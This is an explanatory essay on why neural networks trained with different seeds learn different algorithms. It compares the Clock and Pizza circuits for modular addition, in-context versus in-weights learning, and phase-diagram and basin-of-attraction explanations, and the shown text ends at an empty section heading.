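# Phase diagrams and basins of attraction as explanations of which algorithm a neural network learns

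## Training runs, seeds and two kinds of explanation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. The weights start out random, so two runs with the same network design, dataset and training settings can produce different networks if their random choices differ. Sometimes both networks answer every question correctly but compute the answers in different ways.

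The best-known case is modular addition, in which sums wrap round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock face. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on this task. Some of the networks with perfect accuracy used a procedure called Clock, which adds two angles, and others used one called Pizza, which works from the midpoint between two points on a circle. Much of the difference came from the design of the network, but apparently not all of it. With one fixed design, a wide network with ordinary attention, they obtained a Pizza network only "after several tries". Presumably the other runs with the same settings did not learn Pizza, though the paper does not report how many there were.

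*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) provides firmer evidence. It studies a small transformer that can solve its task either by memorizing the training data or by using examples in its input. The network memorized when the training data held few distinct items and used the examples when it held very many. At around 10,000 items, some runs memorized and others used the examples, even though they differed only in random seed.

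Researchers have two main ways to explain why training runs can produce different algorithms. A phase diagram shows which algorithm appears at each setting of the training process, as water's phase diagram shows whether it is ice, liquid or vapour at each temperature and pressure. A dynamical model treats training as motion through the space of possible weights. It divides the starting points into basins of attraction, and all the points in one basin lead to the same outcome.

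### Training as a dynamical system

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. A network that classifies its input puts out one raw score, a logit, for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest logit is its prediction. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, averaged over examples. Gradient descent lowers this number by many small steps:

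$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of all the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ is the batch of training examples for that step, and the gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Subtracting it moves the weights downhill. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Many experimenters add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

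$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

The decay has strength $\lambda$. Zhong and colleagues used AdamW with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 2$. This optimizer rescales the gradient with running averages but otherwise works in the same way.

Weight decay can keep changing a network's internal structure after the network reaches perfect accuracy. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) followed modular-addition networks long past that point and measured each network's "core", a small set of directions in its internal activity that suffices for the task and without which accuracy falls to near chance. Between 2,000 and 20,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the core grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after the network had learned the task, the core stayed compact.

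A rule that takes a state to its next state is what mathematicians call a dynamical system, and Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write a whole training run in that form:

$$\theta_T = \mathcal{T}^{\,T}(\theta_0;\, \xi)$$

A training run applies the map $\mathcal{T}$, a single training step, $T$ times to the initial weights $\theta_0$. The symbol $\xi$ stands for all the randomness during the run, including the choice of batches, random changes to the examples, and small irregularities in the hardware. If $\xi$ is fixed, the final weights depend only on $\theta_0$.

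They then measured how strong that dependence is. They trained a network for some number of steps, copied it, added noise to the copy, and finished training both on identical batches. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to send the two networks to different minima of the loss, but the same change later in training was not. In textbook chaos a small gap grows exponentially, but neither the distance between the networks nor the rise in loss along the line between them grew that way.

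These measurements of weights, loss and internal representations do not show that the two copies used different procedures, and there is good evidence that networks with very different weights can use the same one. Schiffman trained three transformers from different random starts on a single four-state Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The three networks' weights had almost no similarity, but each network relied on a three-dimensional core, and after a change of coordinates the cores had a correlation of about 0.99. Three more networks, trained on modular addition, all learned to use rotations but differed in which rotations they used and how many. Whether two such networks have learned the same algorithm depends on whether the choice and number of rotations count as part of the algorithm.

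For modular addition, *Seeing is Believing* (2023) fixed one random start and added noise with a standard deviation as small as one millionth. The modules of the final network mostly kept their positions, but the part from the second layer to the output came out quite different. The paper conjectures that training has many branching points at which a small nudge leads into a different basin. The result is consistent with this conjecture but doesn't test it, because the wiring can change while the network stays in the same basin.

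### What the seed fixes and what the recipe fixes

A training recipe is everything the experimenter fixes before a run except the seed: the architecture (the network's design), the data, the optimizer and its numerical settings (hyperparameters), and the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so it determines random choices such as the values of the initial weights and the order of the data. An algorithm's outcome share is the fraction of seeds under one recipe for which the network learns that algorithm.

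The random seed controls different things in different studies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) used ten seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, and each seed set both the initial weights and the split of number pairs into training and test data. If two runs with the same learning rate and weight decay differ, the cause may be the initial weights or the training pairs. Zhong and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so the order of the examples could not affect their results.

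*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) separates the effect of the seed from the effect of the recipe. Every run uses the same data split. Each seed has two runs, one with weight decay 0.5 and one with 1.0, which start from the same initial weights and use the same sequence of batches. Differences within a pair therefore come from the recipe, and differences between seeds at the same weight decay come from the seed. The same initial weights can lead to different outcomes when the weight decay changes, so a map of basins holds only for the recipe that produced it.

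### Circuits, algorithms and the two tasks

A transformer represents each element of its input, called a token, as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head compares the token at one position with the tokens at others and brings over a weighted average of their information, giving the best matches the most weight. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then applies a nonlinear function to the information at each position. A circuit is a part of a network, such as two heads in successive layers, whose weights together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers use "algorithm" to mean the procedure itself, which one can describe without mentioning particular weights and which different circuits may carry out.

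Most of the evidence comes from two tasks. The first is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$, both smaller than a fixed number $p$, and must give the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. With $p = 12$, as on a clock, 8 plus 6 is 2. Zhong and colleagues used $p = 59$, which makes 3,481 possible pairs, and trained on a random 80 per cent of them. Testing on the remaining pairs shows whether a network has only memorized its training set, but it can't distinguish Clock from Pizza, since both procedures answer the unseen pairs perfectly. Telling them apart requires looking inside the network or at the exact pattern of its logits.

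The other task is a form of sequence prediction that a network can solve from its input or from memory. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes in-context learning as the ability to acquire and apply new associations from the input alone, without updating the weights. A network that uses in-weights learning answers from associations stored in its weights during training.

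In their version of the task, Nguyen and Reddy measure in-context and in-weights learning separately. Before training, they generate $K$ items, each a random list of 63 numbers with a permanent label of $+1$ or $-1$. They call $K$ the data diversity. The network receives 100 items with their labels, then one of the 100 again without its label, which it must supply. It can find the earlier copy and read off the label, or it can recall the label from training. To measure in-context learning, they test the network on newly made items, whose labels it can't recall from training. To measure in-weights learning, they test it on a trained item whose labelled copy is missing from the input.

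*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studies a version in which $K$ is the number of Markov chains, each with ten states. The network sees a sequence from one of the chains and predicts the next state. One solution is to count which states followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works even for chains absent from training. Another is to identify which of the $K$ training chains is producing the sequence and use its stored transition probabilities. The second solution predicts well from a shorter sequence, but the weights must store the transition probabilities of all $K$ chains. Because it also uses the context to recognize the chain, the distinction between relying on context and relying on weights is less clear here than with items and labels.

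An induction head does the tallying. Suppose a sequence contains 7 followed by 3, and later ends on another 7. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding 3 also records that a 7 came before it. A head in the second layer matches the final 7 to this record and copies the 3 to the output. When 7 has occurred many times, the head averages over the tokens that came right after it, which gives an estimate of the transition probabilities. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, an item and its label form a single token, so one attention layer can do the matching.

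For a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) traces learning to four directions in weight space. Three correspond to the three steps of the induction head. The fourth corresponds to a memorized map from each token to its usual partner, which is the simplest form of in-weights learning. The induction head and the memorized map compete during training.

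Induction heads tend to appear suddenly. In the experiments of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss first stayed on a plateau, where the network guessed between the two labels in its input, and then fell to almost zero as the induction heads formed. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) found that a transformer trained for longer can shift from in-context to in-weights prediction, and that making real language models memorize more can overwrite their in-context learning. Because the algorithm can change during training, many phase diagrams have training time as one of their axes.

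### Explaining one network

Suppose a network that has learned addition modulo 59 by the Clock algorithm gives 1 for 40 plus 20. One kind of explanation describes the network's parts. The first layer places each number at an angle on a circle, attention multiplies coordinates so that the two angles add, and the output layer gives the highest logit to the number at the resulting angle. Another kind of explanation traces how training updates turned the initial weights into this circuit.

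In 1984 the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished the etiological and constitutive aspects of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a collision between two billiard balls. The etiological part of the explanation traces the balls' paths up to the collision, and the constitutive part describes the interaction that makes up the collision. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives two questions closer to the case of a network: how children develop the capacity to recall episodes from their lives, and how human beings encode such episodes. Answering the first means finding earlier causes, while answering the second means describing the parts inside the system and how they are organized.

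Most work that reverse-engineers networks is constitutive, meaning that it explains how a trained network works. It could describe a Clock network completely without mentioning the seed, and do the same for a Pizza network from the next seed, but the two descriptions would not explain why the runs learned different algorithms. A log of every update would record how training produced the Clock network, but it would not make clear how the network adds. Training is easier to investigate than the development of memory in a child in one respect, because an experimenter who knows the recipe and the seed can replay it, change one thing, and see whether the outcome changes.

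An etiological explanation also needs a definite fact to explain, and with many seeds there are several candidates. Suppose that 30 of 100 seeds under the same training recipe end with Pizza and 70 with Clock.

1. Why did seed 17 end with Pizza?
2. Why do 30 per cent of seeds end with Pizza under this recipe?
3. Why does the share rise to 60 per cent when the network is wider?

An explanation of seed 17's outcome has to mention something that distinguishes it from a seed that ended with Clock. The recipe can't do that, because all 100 runs share it. The 30 per cent is a property of the recipe. It depends on how the recipe distributes starting weights and where training takes them, so no single run's starting weights explain it. The rise to 60 per cent is a difference between two recipes. An experimenter can establish that width causes it by training at both widths and counting the outcomes,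 without knowing why the share was 30 per cent to begin with.

Some recipes explain what a single run learns, while others explain only the share of runs that learn each algorithm. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the network consistently learns in context when there are far more than 10,000 items, so the recipe explains each run as well as the share. Near 10,000 items, the recipe doesn't settle what a single run will learn. Some philosophers see a similar gap in physics, holding that quantum mechanics explains the probability that an atom decays but not the individual decay. Training differs from decay, on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, because the seed and the recipe together determine the result, apart from irregularities in the hardware. The random draws produced from seed 17 therefore helped settle that run's outcome, but "because the seed was 17" is a poor explanation, since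 a different random-number generator would produce different draws from the same number.

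## Deciding which algorithm a trained network has learned

To find an outcome share, a researcher has to classify the trained networks and count each kind. Accuracy can't separate Clock from Pizza, so Zhong and colleagues worked out what each algorithm implies for a network's logits and gradients, then measured how closely each trained network matched those predictions. Two later papers argue that these measurements separate variants of a single algorithm, which would leave much less divergence to explain.

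### The Clock algorithm

Both algorithms begin with a circle. For each input number the network learns an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues analysed most closely, the embeddings place the inputs round a circle:

$$\mathbf{E}_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. With $p = 59$ and $k = 1$, the numbers 0 to 58 go around the circle in order. With $k = 17$, the numbers 0 and 1 lie 17 places apart. A network usually learns several circles with different frequencies.

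The Clock algorithm adds the two angles by means of the standard identities:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

This gives the point on the circle that stands for the sum. The wrapping takes care of itself, since a full turn leads back to the start. The output layer then compares this point with the point for each candidate answer $c$, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The logit for $c$ is

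$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

which equals 1 for the right answer and is smaller for every other.

Every term in the identities multiplies a number that comes from $a$ by a number that comes from $b$. An MLP layer cannot do this directly, because it applies a fixed nonlinear function to weighted sums of its inputs. Attention can, because it scales the information it moves by weights computed from the tokens.

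### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers whose attention they had fixed, so that each position took in the two tokens equally. Such a network can add the embeddings but can't use attention to multiply them. Its starting point is the average of the two embeddings, which is the midpoint between two points on the circle:

$$\tfrac12(\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

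The sum $a+b$ determines which line through the centre the midpoint is on, and the difference $a-b$ determines where on that line it is. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies towards 8, on the opposite side of the centre. Both pairs add up to 4 on a 12-hour clock. All pairs with that sum have midpoints on the line through 2 and 8, so the network has to treat both ends of the line alike. The points closest to one such line form two opposite slices of the disc, and the algorithm is named after these slices.

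Absolute values make the two ends equivalent. Write $t$ for $w(a+b)/2$. Taking the absolute value of each coordinate of the midpoint and subtracting gives

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\,\bigl(|\cos t| - |\sin t|\bigr) \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b)$$

The approximation works because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The two are equal at 0, 45 and 90 degrees and differ by less than 0.2 in between. The same steps with the axes turned by 45 degrees give the matching expression with $\sin w(a+b)$. The networks' nonlinear function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so two ReLU neurons can together compute an absolute value. In practice a network uses more neurons. Zhong and colleagues traced the weights of one Pizza network in which 44 neurons were used for a single circle.

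The output layer makes the same comparison as in the Clock algorithm, and the logit is

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The two logit formulas differ only by the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$. With $p = 59$ and $k = 1$, this factor is about 0.999 when the inputs differ by 1 and about 0.027 when they differ by 29, which puts them almost opposite each other on the circle. The right answer has the highest logit in both cases, but its lead is about 37 times smaller for the distant pair, so a small disturbance could change the answer. The problem can be worse with an even modulus, because two inputs can be exactly opposite. On a clock face, the midpoint of 11 and 5 and the midpoint of 1 and 7 are both at the centre, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums, 4 and 8.

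When a network has several circles, a pair of inputs that is weak on one circle can be strong on another. Zhong and colleagues' main example of a Pizza network has circles with $k = 17$, 3 and 44. By the formula above, their weakest pairs are those that differ by 26, 10 and 2 respectively. For inputs 10 apart, the factor is only 0.027 on the circle with $k = 3$ but 0.93 on the circle with $k = 17$.

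Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in the embeddings. With one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent overall and fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$. With three circles, it was 91.4 per cent. Their Clock example had 100 per cent accuracy with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on $a-b$.

### Gradient symmetricity, distance irrelevance and circularity

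To classify hundreds of networks without inspecting each one, Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into numbers. Gradient symmetricity compares the effects of changing the two embeddings. For a question $a+b$ and a candidate answer $c$, let $g_a$ be the gradient of the logit for $c$ with respect to the embedding of $a$, and let $g_b$ be the same for $b$. The score is the average cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

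$$s_g = \operatorname{mean}_{(a,b,c)}\ \frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{|g_a|\,|g_b|}$$

Zhong and colleagues averaged over a random sample of 100 triples $(a,b,c)$. A pure Pizza network uses only the sum of the embeddings, so a small change to either embedding has the same effect and the score is 1. For a pure Clock network, differentiating the logit formula shows that the gradients differ in direction by the angle $w(a-b)$, whose cosine averages zero over all pairs.

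The measure of distance irrelevance uses only the logits of correct answers. Let $L_{i,j}$ be the logit for the right answer to $i+j$:

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\operatorname{std}_i\,(L_{i,\,i+d})}{\operatorname{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{i,j})}$$

The numerator of $q$ is the typical spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same difference $d$, and the denominator is its spread among all pairs. In a Pizza network the difference largely determines the correct logit, so $q$ is close to 0. A pure Clock network would give every correct answer the same logit, so $q$ would be $0/0$. The measure works on real Clock networks because they are imperfect. In the Clock example, the correct logits varied with $a+b$. Zhong and colleagues had not expected this and tentatively attributed it to errors in the final step.

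Circularity measures whether the embeddings form circles. It is based on how closely each of the first four principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most, follows a single wave as the input number goes from 0 to 58. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular if its average score was at least 99.5 per cent.

| | Pizza example | Clock example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | fixed and uniform | learned |
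| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Circularity | about 99.8% | about 99.8% |

"The Clock and the Pizza" calls its Pizza example Model A and its Clock example Model B. One sentence in the paper swaps the labels, but the measurements show that Model A is the Pizza.

The strongest evidence that Model A learned the Pizza algorithm is how closely the Pizza formula fits its logits. For each of the model's three main circles, Zhong and colleagues compared all 205,379 logits with both the Pizza and Clock formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The Clock formula fits as well as it does because both formulas contain the term $\cos w(a+b-c)$.

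Model B matches its ideal, a pure Clock, less well. A pure Clock should have a gradient symmetricity near zero, but Model B's is 33 per cent, and the small sample probably doesn't explain a gap that large. Some of the model's computation appears to treat the two embeddings symmetrically, as a Pizza network does.

The measurements vary continuously, so classifying a network also requires thresholds. Zhong and colleagues describe a distance irrelevance from 0 to 0.4 as typical of Pizza and from 0.4 to 1 as typical of Clock, but they used a threshold of 0.6 to draw the boundary between the two on their map of attention and width. A network at 0.5 would therefore count as Clock under the first threshold and Pizza under the second. When distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity conflict, they use distance irrelevance to decide whether a network is a Pizza and gradient symmetricity to rule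 out Clock.

### Networks that are neither Clock nor Pizza

Most of the networks that reached perfect accuracy were not circular. Only 34.31 per cent of the one-layer transformers passed the circularity test, as did 9.95, 11.55 and 6.08 per cent of those with two, three and four layers. In the others, the plotted embeddings formed lines or looping curves. Zhong and colleagues removed these networks from their main analysis, so the Clock and Pizza percentages in their main plots are percentages of the circular networks only.

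In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explain that a plot of two principal components shows a circle if both belong to the same frequency and a looping curve if they belong to different frequencies. They demonstrated this on a network trained with modulus 91, and they consider the puzzle of the non-circular embeddings solved. This explains the curves in the plots well, but it doesn't fully explain why some networks failed the circularity test, which scores each component separately. A network with four clean waves would pass even if a plot paired them wrongly, so the failing networks must have components that are not clean waves, perhaps because a single component mixes several frequencies.

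Some circular networks are also hard to classify. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a network can be a hybrid, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. The label can also change during training, as in one network with ordinary attention where they saw an early Pizza-like pattern gradually disappear. The wide network with ordinary attention that became a Pizza after several tries easily met the definition of a Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995.

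### The case that Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

McCracken and colleagues define a network's algorithm as the strategy of the whole network, whereas earlier researchers used the word for the computation on a single circle. They call their proposed strategy the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. By the original theorem, a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. For example, a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must leave remainder 10 when divided by 91. Each of the first two remainders narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, called a coset, and only one candidate belongs to both sets.

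A prime modulus such as 59 has no divisors to use in this way, but a neuron tuned to one frequency still narrows down the possible answers. On the circle with $k = 17$, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, so a neuron that responds most strongly to 0 responds almost as strongly to 7 and 52, and a little less to 14 and 45. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Several frequencies together favour only the right answer, and McCracken and colleagues estimate that the number needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For one choice of safety margin and a 50 per cent chance of success, the estimate is the natural logarithm of the modulus, about 4 for 59.

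Their evidence comes from replacing real neurons with a formula. They model the input to a neuron, before the ReLU, as

$$N(a,b) = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi f a}{p} + \phi^L\right) + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi f b}{p} + \phi^R\right)$$

where $f$ is the neuron's frequency and $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ are its phases, which say where on the circle it responds most to each input. They substituted fitted waves for the neurons of their trained networks, ten for each setting of learning rate and weight decay. Over a large part of the settings, all ten kept perfect accuracy. In transformers, the formula fitted the first layer well, but later layers also needed waves in $a+b$.

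Clock and Pizza can both exist under this argument. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a graph search method that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they grant that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features. On this account, Zhong and colleagues found two implementations of one strategy.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the circuits match too. They group all the neurons that share a frequency and study the group as one object. Suppose that each neuron has equal phases, $\phi^L = \phi^R = \phi$. With $\theta_a = 2\pi f a/p$, the formula for a neuron becomes

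$$N(a,b) = (\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

Every neuron in the group then depends on the same two numbers, the coordinates of $\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b$. These points fill a disc, as the Pizza algorithm requires. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons depend on four numbers and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock's representation, a single circle for $a+b$, can't occur in the first layer under these conditions. The conclusion depends heavily on the formula for the neuron, which already excludes the Clock because no function of $a$ plus a function of $b$ equals $\cos w(a+b)$. The question is whether the formula describes trained networks.

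They tested this on the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had made public in 2023. For one frequency in each network, they found the principal components of the neurons' inputs. Two components explained over 99 per cent of the variance in both the Clock and the Pizza examples, and both plots showed a disc. In a network that received the two embeddings side by side, with no attention, four components each explained about 25 per cent, as expected for a torus. Zhong and colleagues had also trained networks of this kind and found logits similar to the Clock's but not the same, but they did not settle which algorithm these networks had learned.

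For a larger comparison, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs. They recorded the input pair to which each neuron responded most strongly, which lies on the line $a = b$ if the neuron's phases are equal. They compared the distributions of these pairs between designs using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The discrepancy was 0.034 between uniform and learned attention (0.024 according to a figure caption), and 0.17 to 0.20 between either of them and the side-by-side design. The difference between the two attention designs is small but statistically significant.

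They also counted the holes in the shapes that the neurons' inputs form, which distinguishes a disc (no holes) from a circle (one loop) and a torus (two loops and a cavity). Over 100 seeds at each depth from one to three layers, both kinds of attention mostly gave discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later layers. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a workshop abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, describes the result using both algorithms' names. It reports that each design contains Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and in the logits.

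### What can be said in reply

The 2023 measurements themselves remain correct. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetricity on their own networks, using every possible triple, the discrepancy between uniform and learned attention was 0.775. They label this a very strong difference in their table but call the distance small in the text. Distance irrelevance separated the designs less, with a discrepancy of 0.208, and neither measure told them apart in every case. They think both measures detect how much a neuron's two phases differ. If so, Clock and Pizza are regions on a continuous scale, and networks could still cluster in different regions under different recipes.

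They also report a difference in mechanism. In the network with learned attention, some first-layer neurons carry an extra wave that depends on $a+b$, which is the product the Clock algorithm needs. They describe attention here as a nonlinearity too weak to give every neuron such a term. The extra term could still matter a great deal when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite. Both coordinates of the disc are then close to zero, so a term that makes up less than one per cent of the overall variance may be most of the available signal. That might explain why the Clock example, though its neurons form a disc, did not lose accuracy at particular values of $a-b$ when Zhong and colleagues reduced it to one circle. Neither group tested this, but an experimenter could remove the extra term and check whether the network fails on nearly opposite pairs.

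The large comparison also used a different training recipe. Zhong and colleagues trained on all their training pairs at once with a weight decay of 2. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used batches of 59 pairs, a different optimizer and much weaker regularization, and they gave the two attention designs different learning rates. The results from their 703 networks may therefore not hold for the 2023 recipe, for which the direct evidence is the analysis of the two published networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained only with fully uniform or fully learned attention, so their results don't cover the intermediate settings where Zhong and colleagues found the change from Pizza to Clock.

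Researchers have not settled on one description of the algorithms that networks learn for modular addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock* (not the Nguyen who co-authored with Reddy), still describes Clock and Pizza as two algorithms, while citing the proposal that unifies them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes trained two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among waves of different frequencies.

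### The number of algorithms depends on the criterion

The two published networks count as the same or as different depending on what a researcher compares:

| What the researcher compares | Kinds | The two 2023 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy of the whole network | one | same |
| Shape of the first layer's input for one frequency | disc or torus | same |
| Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance | Clock or Pizza, with hybrids between them | different |
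| Exact set of frequencies | thousands | different |

The last row follows from counting the possible sets of frequencies. With a modulus of 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, because $k$ and $59-k$ describe the same circle in opposite directions. A network that uses three of them can use any of 3,654 sets. Multiplying every input by the same number turns some of these sets into others, and treating such sets as equivalent still leaves 126. Under the criterion in that row, nearly every seed could count as a separate outcome.

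The share of runs that learn each algorithm therefore depends on the criterion used to tell the algorithms apart. If 30 of 100 runs are Pizza and 70 are Clock by the measurements of Zhong and colleagues, all 100 still have the same outcome by the definition of McCracken and colleagues, and there is no difference between seeds to explain.

Which criterion is useful depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how many frequencies a network needs as the modulus grows can ignore the distinction between Clock and Pizza, since Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found almost the same logarithmic trend for both kinds of attention. The distinction matters for predicting which sums a network will get wrong after losing some of its circles, because only the Pizza example failed at particular differences between the inputs. A map of attention and width would therefore need a boundary between the two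 algorithms for the second question but not for the first.

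## A phase diagram over attention and width for modular addition

Unlike the Pizza algorithm, the Clock algorithm relies on attention to multiply. To find out how attention affects which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with different attention strengths and widths, then drew a phase diagram from the results.

### Building the map

Each position in these networks takes in a weighted sum of information from the two input tokens. Ordinary attention computes the two weights from the tokens themselves and makes them add up to 1. Zhong and colleagues replaced the matrix of weights, $M$, with a blend:

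$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

$J$ is a matrix of ones, and the attention rate $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the network has ordinary attention. At $\alpha = 0$ every attention weight is 1 whatever the tokens are, so attention can only add the tokens' value vectors.

Suppose that ordinary attention gives the two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the blend turns these into 0.95 and 0.55, and at $\alpha = 0$ both are 1. The gap between the weights shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0, in proportion to $\alpha$. The network can use only this gap to multiply, because it is the part that varies with the tokens. The sum of the weights also grows from 1 to 1.5 to 2, so turning attention down tends to make the signal larger. Training can rescale the signal, so the extra size may not matter, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the smaller gap. A constant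 matrix with 0.5 in every entry would have kept the sum at 1.

The second axis is the width $d$, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Every network has four attention heads, each using a quarter of the $d$ dimensions, and an MLP layer of $4d$ neurons. The MLP layer therefore has 128 neurons in the narrowest networks on the map ($d = 32$) and 2,048 in the widest ($d = 512$).

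In the first set of runs, Zhong and colleagues kept the width at 128 and drew $\alpha$ at random between 0 and 1. In the second, they also drew the width at random between 32 and 512, on a logarithmic scale. The third set used networks with two, three or four layers and width 128. They trained every network for 20,000 epochs and discarded the minority that still made mistakes on the validation pairs. They then computed gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance for each remaining network and plotted the network as a point.

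To draw the boundary they used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They asked whether a network's gradient symmetricity was above 98 per cent, and whether its distance irrelevance was below 0.6. A yes to either question points to Pizza. The method fits a probability of the form

$$s(\alpha, w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1\alpha+\beta_2 w)}}$$

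where $w$ is the width or its logarithm and the fit chooses the three numbers $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. The boundary is the line on which $s$ equals one half.

### The result and the proposed explanation

Among networks with circular embeddings, Pizza was more common at low attention rates and Clock at high ones. The transition occurred at higher attention rates in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues describe the boundary as almost linear in attention rate and width. The fitted line isn't evidence of this, because this kind of logistic regression draws a straight boundary through any data. The evidence has to come from how the points lie on either side of the line, or from a fit that allows a curved boundary.

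The change from Pizza to Clock also appeared with a smoother function in place of the ReLU, with separate embeddings for the two tokens, and with an equals sign added to the input. Gibson and colleagues made a similar check on their map of data diversity and training time, and found the same phases in every variant they trained except a one-layer model.

In their explanation, attention and the linear layers (the weight matrices outside attention, including those of the MLP) favor different algorithms, and the network learns the one favored by whichever is stronger. Raising $\alpha$ strengthens attention. Widening the network strengthens the linear layers because they gain neurons and dimensions, while each attention weight remains a single number regardless of the length of the vectors it multiplies.

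The evidence is stronger for the effect of attention than for the effect of width. Zhong and colleagues set $\alpha$ at random, so they can be confident that it caused the change in the networks, apart from the question of signal size. The reason is also clear, since a network whose attention weights hardly vary with the tokens has little to multiply with. Width is harder to interpret because the embeddings, the heads and the MLP all grow together. An experimenter could test the explanation by adding only MLP neurons. If the boundary still rose, the linear layers would be the likely cause.

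In a side experiment that comes close to this test, Zhong and colleagues trained several designs with no attention. Those with an additional layer after the embeddings were more Pizza-like than a design with a single hidden layer, with lower distance irrelevance and higher circularity. This fits the idea that more capacity in the linear layers favours Pizza. But because none of these networks had attention, the experiment gives little evidence about how the relative strength of attention and linear layers affects which algorithm a network learns.

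They also tested a prediction of the map. If the boundary keeps rising with width, at some width it must reach $\alpha = 1$, and beyond that width even ordinary attention should give a Pizza. This was why they trained the networks of width 1024, twice the largest width on the map, that gave a Pizza after several tries. That is a success for the map, because ordinary attention had until then been the standard way to get a Clock. It shows that networks at this setting can learn a Pizza. But if the boundary had already passed $\alpha = 1$, more than half of the circular networks should be Pizzas, and one success after several tries is weak evidence for that. The failed tries might have been Clocks or non-circular.

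### Discarded runs, thresholds and seeds

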